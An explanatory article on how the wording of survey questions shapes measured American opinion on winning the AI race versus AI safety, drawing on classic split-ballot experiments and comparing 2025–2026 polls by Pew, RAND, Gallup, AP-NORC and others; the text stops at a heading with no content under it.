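# How question wording shapes measured public attitudes on AI races and AI safety

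## What do these polls ask, and why can wording change the answer?

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) policy measure what the public wants governments and companies to do about AI. Many concern two goals that can conflict. One is speed, which means developing more capable AI systems quickly, often to keep one country ahead of its rivals in what politicians and journalists call an AI race. The other is safety, which in these polls usually means testing, restricting or delaying AI systems to reduce the harm they cause. Polling firms, universities, companies and campaign groups run or pay for these polls, mostly in the United States, and both supporters and opponents of AI regulation cite the results.

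Poll results on AI can look contradictory. Most people may favor slower AI development in one poll and want their country to win the AI race in another. Some of the contradiction is real, since a person can want both things, but some of it comes from how the questions are worded. Survey researchers have compared alternative wordings since at least 1941, and they regularly find gaps of 10 or 20 percentage points between two versions of a question. The classic experiments deal with older subjects such as free speech, war and government spending. They are useful for reading AI polls mainly because they help explain how people come up with an answer and which features of a question change it.

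### Four common formats

An item is a survey question and its answer options. Most items on AI policy follow one of four formats. The examples in the table are invented.

| Format | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Importance rating | How important is it that companies test AI systems for dangers before releasing them? (Very, somewhat, not very or not at all important) |
| Support or oppose | Do you support or oppose a law requiring safety tests before the release of powerful AI systems? |
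| Agree or disagree | Do you agree or disagree that the government should slow down AI development? |
| Forced choice | Which is closer to your view? The government should make AI safer, even if development slows. Or: the government should speed up AI development, even if some risks remain. |

An importance rating lets the same person call both AI safety and national leadership in AI "very important" without saying which they would give up. A support-or-oppose item names a single policy but no alternative, so one respondent compares it with no law at all while another compares it with a stricter law. Agree-or-disagree items present only one side's statement. In a forced choice, respondents pick one of two or more stated positions, sometimes with a "not sure" option. When the positions are competing goals, such as safety and speed, the question is a trade-off item. Its "even if" part, which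 states what choosing an option would give up, is the cost clause.

Mentioning a policy's possible harms in a poll question can remove majority support for it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a methods guide from an American polling organisation, gives an example from January 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Some 68% of respondents favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 25% opposed it. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% were in favour and 48% against. Neither figure is the true level of support, because a person could consistently favour a war when the question doesn't mention casualties and oppose one with thousands of American casualties.

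The answers a poll offers also affect the results. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked some respondents to name in their own words the issue that had mattered most to their vote, and 35% named the economy. Others heard a list of five issues that included the economy, and 58% chose it. Those who heard the list could name an issue that wasn't on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of the people who were given no list. So a poll on AI that offers jobs, privacy and competition with China as possible concerns is a poor measure of how many people worry about a loss of human control over AI.

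### How people arrive at an answer

Panel studies, in which researchers interview the same people several times, suggest that on many subjects people don't already hold opinions for a poll to bring out. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse described interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans at intervals of about two years. On a typical item, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

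Converse's explanation was that, on any given issue, some people hold fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. This would account for the 13 in 20 if 6 people held fixed opinions and repeated their answers, while the other 14 guessed and 7 of them happened to guess the same way again. The evidence for randomness was that people's first answers predicted their third answers, given four years after the first, just as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their second answers would have predicted the third better. The data fitted this model almost perfectly for one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone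 with no prior opinion makes up on the spot.

Other scholars replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought both accounts inadequate. They argued that most people hold "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue, on both sides of most issues. People answer by averaging whichever considerations are in their minds at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have considered recently, including any that the wording of the question has just raised.

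One respondent in their data, a teacher, strongly favoured more government services and spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher plainly had opinions in both months, but they differed because a different part of the subject had come to mind.

The data came from a 1987 pilot study that asked people about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and had them say in their own words what the questions brought to mind. Among people who described their thoughts after answering, 36% to 48% showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75% of those who were made to stop and think first. People's remarks also tended to lean the same way as their answers, with an average correlation of about 0.4 for remarks made before the answer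 and 0.7 for remarks made after it (1 would be a perfect match). The lower figure seems more reliable because later remarks may partly be a defence of the answer, although Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to coding errors. They also acknowledged that a correlation does not prove that the thoughts produced the answers. A rival school in psychology holds that people often just recall a judgment they made earlier.

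Zaller and Feldman's account seems likely to apply well to AI policy. Someone might have read about chatbots giving dangerous advice, have a cousin who lost work to automation, like using AI at the office and have heard that China is catching up. That person has reasons to give several different answers about whether to slow AI down, and a question that opens with China will bring different reasons to mind from one that opens with dangerous advice.

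Looking back much later on a 1992 book that developed the theory further, Zaller wrote that the model leaves out some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape. Well-informed people are also susceptible to wording. Zaller and Feldman cite research in which seemingly irrelevant features of a questionnaire affected all types of respondent.

### Same content, or a different emphasis

Researchers call many of these effects "framing", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, complained that the field had no consensus on what a framing effect is. The most useful distinction is between equivalence framing, which changes the words while keeping the logical content the same, and emphasis framing, which changes answers by making one consideration, such as rivalry with China, more prominent. Brugman (2025),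 in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, treats this distinction as a source of continuing debate.

Donald Rugg published the standard example of equivalence framing in 1941. He asked one group, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked another the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, even though not allowing the speeches means forbidding them. If the two groups were alike, about a fifth of the public would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who wrote the standard book on such experiments, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), confirmed the asymmetry decades after Rugg.

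Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Another possibility is that people have the same attitude under both wordings but are less willing to say yes to a word as strong as "forbid". Holleman's *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) asks whether the gap arises when people work out what they think or when they fit their opinion to the answer options. If it arises at the later stage, "54% would forbid" and "75% would not allow" reflect the same views, and the 21-point gap reflects how willing people are to endorse a strong word.

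Many wording changes fall between equivalence and emphasis. In 2005 Pew found that 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide". Both wordings describe the same act, but "suicide" has moral and religious associations. In a January 2002 experiment, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, and 52% chose it, even though it is only one part of foreign policy.

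Background information can have an effect even when the writer tries to keep it neutral. Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022), in *Putting Things in Context*, who worked at the polling firm HarrisX, divided 12,053 American adults at random among four versions of questions on little-known subjects: no background, neutral background, favourable background and unfavourable background. For the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, the results were:

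| Answer | No background | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 45% | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| Oppose | 9% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Don't know | 46% | 25% | 27% | 29% |

Even the hostile description raised support by 15 points. It also raised support for regulating blockchain by 9 points, though for plant-based meat it increased opposition, as one would expect. It is unclear why an unfavourable description would increase support. Most AI bills and proposals are unfamiliar, so nearly every poll question about them has to include a description, and it may be impossible to write one that doesn't change opinion.

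Pollsters cannot produce any result they want by changing the wording, and HarrisX could not do so even with hostile descriptions. *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys* (Schuman, 2008) warns against both "survey fundamentalism", which takes percentages literally, and "survey cynicism", which assumes that investigators can get whatever answer they want. Some items are leading questions, meaning that their wording pushes respondents towards one answer. But a reaction to wording can also be sensible. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) suggest that framing effects may be a rational response to differences in what the language conveys. This explanation is more convincing when a question adds a casualty figure than when it replaces "forbid" with "allow".

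### Agreement, order and "don't know"

Some wording effects have little to do with a question's subject. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Psychologists have explained it as a personality trait, as deference to the interviewer, and as a rule of thumb people use when they don't know how to respond. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023) by writing a reversed version of each statement. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others judged the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who say "true" to the first statement should equal the share who say "false" to its reverse. Across 53 questions in the United States and China, the shares usually differed, and in some cases the original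 wording overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

The same method yields a correction. Suppose that 70% agree that the government should slow AI development, and that in a matching group 50% disagree with the statement that it should not. Both figures count people who want a slowdown, but acquiescence inflates the 70% and deflates the 50%. If it pulls equally hard in both directions, the estimate is the midpoint:

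(70 + 50) / 2 = 60%, with acquiescence worth (70 − 50) / 2 = 10 points.

Hill and Roberts studied rumours and facts, and the tendency to agree could well have a smaller effect on policy opinions. Still, if people agree by default when a subject is new to them, they are likely to do so when asked about AI regulation. Pew advises pollsters to offer a choice between two opposing statements instead of asking whether people agree with one, partly because less educated and less informed people are more prone to agree, which distorts comparisons between groups as well as the overall result.

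The order of the options can also affect answers. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list, while people on the telephone tend to choose the ones they heard last. To deal with this, pollsters shuffle the options or, for a scale running from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", reverse it for half the sample. Shuffling spreads the bias evenly so that no single answer benefits, but it does not remove the bias.

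Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work recommends that anyone who wants informed opinion offer a "don't know" option. Leaving it out pushes people without an opinion to pick a side, and dropping the "don't know" answers when reporting results can have the same effect. In the HarrisX experiment, 45% of people who saw no background supported the European privacy law. The same answers give 83% support if those who did not know are excluded, and net support (the percentage in support minus the percentage opposed) of 36 points.

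Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if they had first been asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Pew found smaller effects in its own surveys. In December 2008, 78% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% were when asked straight after a question about President Bush's performance. Sometimes an earlier question leads people to answer a later one more similarly. When respondents had just been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, 81% thought Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, against 66% otherwise. A question on AI safety that follows six questions on AI disasters is, for practical purposes, a different question. Readers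 can check for this only if the pollster publishes a topline, the document that gives a poll's exact wording and overall results, with the questions in the order respondents saw them.

### Wording or something else?

When two published polls disagree, they usually differ in more than their questions. Their samples may come from different sources. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically sign up to take online surveys for small rewards. A pollster recruits a probability panel by random sampling, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found probability samples in only 18% of the AI opinion surveys they examined, most of them academic. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population, and 43% used online samples with neither.

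Polls may also survey different populations. One may cover all adults and another only likely voters, a group each pollster defines in its own way. Voters are on average older and more educated than non-voters, so if age or education is correlated with views on AI, the two polls' results will differ even with identical questions. Dates matter too, because AI and the news about it change quickly. A poll taken the week after a well-publicised AI accident measures a different mood from one taken six months earlier. Switching from telephone to online interviews has also complicated some of Pew's long-running trends.

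Random assignment avoids all of these problems. In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster randomly divides one sample into groups and gives each group a different wording. The groups come from the same source and population and answer at the same time, so apart from chance they differ only in the wording they saw. This works even within an opt-in panel, although an effect measured among volunteers might be larger or smaller in the general public.

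Chance remains, and its size is easy to work out. Take 1,000 respondents in two halves of 500, with about 50% support in each. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically stray through luck alone, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

For the usual 95% test, a researcher multiplies this by 1.96 to get 6.2, so the halves must differ by more than about 6 points before the researcher can attribute the difference to the wording. If wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one experiment in twenty. With samples of this size, Rugg's 21-point gap would pass easily, and the 7-point gap between Pew's two versions of the assisted-dying question would pass narrowly.

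A gap of 4 points would fail the test, but the wording could still matter, since the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 10 points. Subgroup comparisons need a larger gap to pass. If 300 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, with 150 in each half, the threshold for them is about 11 points. For two separate polls of 1,000 people each, the threshold is about 4.4 points, but passing it rules out only sampling chance. The gap could still come from differences in sample source, population or date, as well as wording.

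## How much do people want their country to lead in AI?

Most Americans say it is important for the United States to lead the world in AI, at least when pollsters don't mention trade-offs. It is harder to tell how much they care, because the published percentages depend on which answers the pollster adds together, and some questions assume that the United States is ahead, which many respondents don't believe.

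The plainest question is in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026. It asked how important it was, if at all, for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

### Where to cut the scale

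In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% of Americans say it is extremely important to lead in AI, 21% very important, 34% somewhat important, 13% not too important and 9% not at all important. A headline writer can accurately report that 77% think it is important, by counting everyone from "somewhat" upwards, or that fewer than half (43%) think it matters much, by counting only the top two answers. Pew reported the results both ways, giving the 43% in its opening paragraphs and writing further down that most Americans think leading is at least somewhat important.

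The 43% is probably the better guide to how many people care. "Somewhat important" is the middle answer of the five, so people with no strong feelings are likely to pick it, and the 77% includes all of them as supporters of American leadership. Some may have had no opinion at all. The Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire offered "not sure" on the previous question, about whether the United States or China is more advanced, and a third of respondents chose it. The leadership question had no such option online, and telephone interviewers accepted "don't know" only from people who volunteered it.

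When pollsters offer a "don't know" option, many people choose it. In a June 2025 survey of 1,022 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, and the polling firm Ipsos, 41% said they didn't know enough to say whether the federal government should spend more, less or the same on technologies like AI and quantum computing. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports only the top answer on the scale for each threat and benefit listed, because majorities had rated every one as at least somewhat important, as a footnote explains.

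The cut also affects how divided the public looks. In the table, people who lean towards a party count as its supporters.

| Group (Pew, June 2026) | Extremely or very important | At least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 77% |
| Republicans | 54% | 86% |
| Democrats | 34% | 69% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 63% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 72% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 84% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 86% |

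The oldest group is more than twice as likely as the youngest to call American leadership extremely or very important. With the looser cut, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 23, and a clear majority of the young seem to want their country to lead. The share of Democrats who think it important likewise rises from a third on the stricter cut to more than two-thirds on the looser one. The groups are in the same order in both columns, though. Men also care more than women about leading (50% against 36% on the stricter cut), and graduates care more than people without a degree (50% against 39%).

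RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported a much stronger headline result from an earlier survey. The American research institute questioned 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel in spring 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI "development and use", from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Some 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND described the results as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shared the White House's belief that AI was a contest the country had to win.

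Only 37% chose the point on the scale labelled "critical", which means much the same as "crucial". Adding those who chose 9 brings the total to 44%, and adding those who chose 8 makes it a majority, at 56%. The 72% also includes people who chose 6, one step above the midpoint. The headline is stronger than the data, though RAND published the whole distribution, so readers can check this.

The difference between RAND's results and Pew's depends on how their scales are matched. If Pew's "extremely" and "very" important correspond to 10 and 9 on RAND's scale, the results are almost identical, at 43% and 44%. But that match is arbitrary. The top two of Pew's five answers cover roughly the top two-fifths of a scale, which on RAND's would mean 7 and above, and 65% of RAND's respondents chose a number in that range.

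Comparing averages avoids the need for a cut. If Pew's five answers are spaced evenly from 0 to 10 and the 1% who gave no answer are left out, the average is

(22 × 10 + 21 × 7.5 + 34 × 5 + 13 × 2.5 + 9 × 0) / 99 ≈ 5.9.

RAND's average is about 7.3, so its respondents appear to want leadership more, even without a cutoff. But this comparison assumes that Pew's answer options are evenly spaced. If "very important" means about 9 to respondents and "somewhat important" means about 6.5, Pew's average rises to 6.7 and the gap shrinks by more than half.

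Wording could explain some of the rest. RAND's top label mentions the national interest, which may bring security and rivalry to mind. Someone who cares little about AI personally could still agree that it is critical to the country. The labels at the ends of the scale may also have attracted answers, since 37% chose 10 but only 7% chose 9. Adding "use" to "development" gives people another reason to rate leadership highly.

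Opinion may also have changed in the year or so between the surveys. The British research firm Public First found that the share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% in 2026 (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). A split-ballot experiment using both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the date.

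The two surveys agree more closely on which groups care most. RAND also found higher ratings among men and older people, and lower ratings among those with no more than a high school diploma. People who said they were more familiar with AI valued American leadership more, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND inferred that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that worry about China leading comes from broader views of China. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

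In 2025, the polling company Gallup ran a third survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with technological rivalry. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is close to Pew's looser figure.

### Rating several goals separately

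RAND wrote that the public appears to agree that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority". Its question about American leadership can't establish this, because respondents rated leadership on its own, without comparing it with other goals.

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked people how important each of several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. It surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Most people also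 gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, while about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while competing with other countries mattered more to Republicans, as in Pew's survey. The overall result for competition is close to Pew's 43%, even though competing with China and leading the world are different goals. Both pollsters combined "extremely" and "very" important responses, so their figures are easier to compare with each other than with RAND's.

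Respondents did not have to choose between human control of AI and competition with China, so these ratings don't show that Americans would choose control by about 80 to 45. If exactly 80% rated control highly and 45% rated competition highly, at least 25% must have rated both highly, since the two shares add up to 125%, and as many as 45% may have done so.

Even a respondent's complete set of ratings would not show how much of one goal they would give up for the other. Two people could both call human control extremely important and competition very important, yet disagree about policy. One might accept a two-year delay in AI development for a modest improvement in safety, while the other wouldn't accept a delay of two months. Someone else might rate both goals highly because they think the country can have both, for example if they believe that controllable AI will also sell better.

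A rating also mixes how much someone values a goal with how much they think remains to be done. A person who is sure American companies are far ahead may give competition with China a low rating because they think it needs no help from the government. Another may give the same rating because they don't care who wins.

The ratings still suggest that people would probably choose control over competition if they had to pick one, because far more people feel strongly about control. The Gallup survey is consistent with this, since most respondents thought it important to have the most advanced AI, but most would keep safety rules even if that slowed development.

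### Who do people think is ahead?

Politicians and pollsters often talk about keeping America's lead in AI, which assumes that the country already has one. According to a passage quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), the Politico Poll of September 2026 found that many Americans "prioritize maintaining a lead over other countries, including China". But in Pew's June survey, only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

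Even among Republicans, who care more about leading, only 17% thought the United States was ahead, while 30% thought China was. Among Democrats, the figures were 9% and 43%. People who use AI chatbots were more likely than others to think the United States was ahead (16% against 9%), but 36% of each group thought China was.

A year earlier, the Gallup survey had found that only 12% of Americans thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind, and 32% were unsure. 15% were confident that it would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, by comparison, nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space.

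Public First's 2026 poll, which Politico reported in the same month as Pew's survey, got very different results. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The American figures come from Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*.

| Who is ahead in AI? (American respondents) | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 51% |
| About equal | 18% | – |
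| China | 36% | 24% |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

Public First's three answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who think the countries are level. The lack of a tie option can't fully explain why its results differ from Pew's. Even if all of Pew's "about equal" group had picked the United States, the US share would have reached only 30%. Without a tie option, we would also expect more people to choose China, but fewer did.

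The wording may matter more. Dahlkamp says the poll measured which country people see as the dominant "AI superpower", while The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says it was about "capability and innovation". Americans may be more willing to call their country a superpower than to call it "more advanced". Differences between the samples could also have contributed. The two figures are 39 points apart, so neither is a safe estimate of how many Americans believe their country leads.

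More respondents chose China than the United States in every country surveyed except Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. In Canada and France, 40% chose China and 27% the United States, while in Britain 44% chose China and 26% the United States. These are pluralities, although The Next Web wrote that "a clear majority" put China ahead in each of the 11 countries where it came first. According to GZERO Media (2026), slightly more than one in three people across the 15 countries counted the development of AI among their main concerns for the coming five years, which put it ahead of geopolitical rivalry.

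The meaning of a poll question depends more on who respondents believe is ahead in AI than on who is really ahead. A March 2026 poll by Napolitan News (2026) offered the option of strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". A month later, Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a question that presented strict regulation as potentially giving up America's lead.

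Someone who thinks China already leads could read such a question in several ways. They might decide that the United States has no lead to lose by regulating, and choose regulation more readily than if they thought it was ahead. They might take the question to be about catching up, and conclude that the country can't risk any delay. Or they might accept the premise for the sake of answering, as people often do in conversation. Because the first reading would raise support for regulation and the second would lower it, there is no simple way to correct the overall result for these respondents.

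People who aren't sure which country leads in AI can infer from the phrase "keeping our lead" that their own does. This could affect their answers, since the HarrisX experiment showed that even a short description can change opinions on an unfamiliar subject.

Pew's leadership question avoids the assumption, since a person can want the United States to be the world's leader whether or not it is one now. A smaller weakness is that the question came directly after the one comparing the United States with China, so respondents had just been thinking about a rival even though the leadership question names none. Pew asked everyone the two questions in the same order, so its data can't show whether the order affected the answers.

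Wanting one's country to lead is different from believing that it does, in other fields as well as AI. In October 2025 Republicans and Democrats both thought it important for the United States to be a world leader in science, but most Democrats thought it was losing ground, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think the country is losing or gaining ground in science*. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to think that China is ahead in AI. So when the parties give different answers to a question about keeping the lead, part of the gap may come from disagreement about whether the United States is ahead.

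## Why do questions about safety and speed give such different results?

When a question doesn't mention China, most Americans prefer safer or slower AI development to faster development. That majority ranges from about 60% to 80%, and the share who want more speed ranges from 2% to 23%. The results differ partly because pollsters ask about different things. Some ask whether AI is developing too fast, which is a judgment about the present, while others make people choose between two policies. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from details such as whether people can answer "not sure" and what they would give up under each option.

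The most detailed trade-off question comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. A Harris poll covered in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) offered a similar choice about companies. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours regulation, asked for a one-word priority and published the answers in *Trump and AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, measured support for slow and heavily regulated development.

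Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI without offering a trade-off. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown of answers to AP-NORC's question. Pew Research Center (2026) had asked a very similar question in February. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) separates slowing AI development from stopping it. In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's exact question.

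| Poll | Question and options | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | The government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly; or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing those rules | US adults, 2025 | Rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
| Harris, in Axios | Companies should take their time and get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later; or develop it quickly for the sake of earlier breakthroughs, even if that means mistakes | 2,123 US adults, May 2025 | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
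| AI Policy Institute, in *Trump and AI* | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety; innovation; not sure | 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% |
| Future of Life Institute | Support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | US adults, 2025 | Nearly three-quarters in support |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
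| Pew Research Center | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." Too quickly; too slowly; at about the right pace; not sure | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| CBS News | Slowing AI development or stopping it | Americans, published 18 September 2026 | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises results on AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figure for the trade-off between safety and speed. Repeating that question would be useful because the share of people who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68% in a year, and people became less optimistic about its effects on jobs and the economy.

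### Judging the pace

AP-NORC and Pew found almost the same share of people who think AI is moving too fast (64% and 63%), but their other results differ. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. In AP-NORC's poll, 99% chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". AP-NORC's share was 8 points higher than Pew's for "about right" and 6 points higher for "too slow". Those 14 points are nearly the size of Pew's "not sure" group, so people with no opinion may have chosen those two answers when "not sure" wasn't offered.

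This makes the agreement between the headline figures less reassuring. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's poll (63 / 84), compared with 65% in AP-NORC's (64 / 99). Opinion could have shifted between February and September, but respondents may also have understood AP-NORC's question differently. It was about AI technology in the United States, according to Labow, whereas Pew's named no country. Someone who believes the United States has fallen behind might say American AI is developing too slowly without wanting AI in general to go faster.

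The order of the answers can't explain much of Pew's result. Pew randomly switched the order of "too quickly" and "too slowly", so about half the sample saw "too slowly" first. Since only 2% of the whole sample chose it, at most about 4% of that half can have chosen it. Pew always listed "about right" after both, which may have lowered its share by a few points if some people chose an answer because it was near the top.

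Two other polls that asked about pace got different results. Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) describes a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three said the pace was about right. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll. Fox asked voters about the use of AI, while Economist/YouGov asked Americans about its development, so the 11-point gap could reflect who answered, what they were judging, or when they were asked.

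A small change in a question's wording can change what it measures. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. A person can be surprised by the speed of AI and pleased about it, so the 51% doesn't measure the share who think it is too fast. Journalists sometimes blur such differences. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports on the Harris poll, which asked how companies should develop AI. Someone who wants companies to work slowly and carefully may believe that most already do, and so may not think AI is advancing too quickly.

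### Slowing or stopping

People who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about what should happen next. One might want companies to spend an extra month on testing, and another might want them to stop altogether. Both would answer "too fast" to a question about pace. Both would also choose the slow option if the only choices were fast and slow, because it is the closest option to stopping.

The CBS News result is useful because it separates slowing from stopping, but how to interpret it depends on the question format. If people rate slowing and stopping in separate questions, majority support for one and not the other would mean that many people distinguish between them. If slowing, stopping and carrying on are options in a single question, slowing also benefits from being the compromise. Research on consumer choice has found that an option often becomes more popular when a more extreme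 one appears beside it, and "slow down" looks more moderate when "stop" is also an option.

The word a question uses for stopping probably matters too. Just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute survey supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. This doesn't necessarily contradict CBS's finding, since a pause that ends when a condition is met can seem like a delay.

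The date of the September polls is another reason for caution. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown that month, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and President Trump was resisting the idea. People who had followed the news may have taken "slow" to mean those leaders' proposal. But in Pew's poll seven months earlier, well before the dispute, 63% already thought AI was moving too fast.

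### Existing rules and popular extras

In Gallup's question, people choose whether to "maintain" rules or accept "reducing" them. People tend to prefer whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias, so the wording favors the safety option. It also implies that there are rules to maintain. The United States had no general federal law on AI safety in 2025, although some states had their own rules and older laws on privacy and fraud also applied. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the survey did not ask people which rules they wanted to keep.

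The 80% result is therefore weaker evidence of demand for new laws than it might seem. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, listed it in a memo on voters' demand for a "crackdown" on big technology companies and AI. Some of the 80% may well want a crackdown, but they told Gallup only that they would not give up existing rules for speed.

The question also combines AI safety with data security. In Pew's February survey, 71% agreed that AI would make their personal data less secure, according to The Next Web (2026). A respondent who has never thought about an AI system escaping human control might still choose the rules to protect their medical records. Gallup can't tell how many people chose the rules for that reason, because respondents couldn't choose to keep one kind of rule and reduce the other.

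Other pollsters have combined safety or slowness with something hard to oppose. The Harris poll paired the slow option with getting AI "right the first time". In May 2026, Fox News contrasted promoting innovation with protecting the public interest, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most voters put the public interest first. Few people oppose the public interest, and some would say innovation is part of it.

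Combining two policies in one option can also reduce support for it. The Future of Life Institute's option was both slow and heavily regulated, so people who wanted strict rules without a slowdown might have rejected it, as might people who wanted companies to slow down voluntarily. The figure of nearly three-quarters could therefore be higher or lower than the share who want slower development.

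### What would each option cost?

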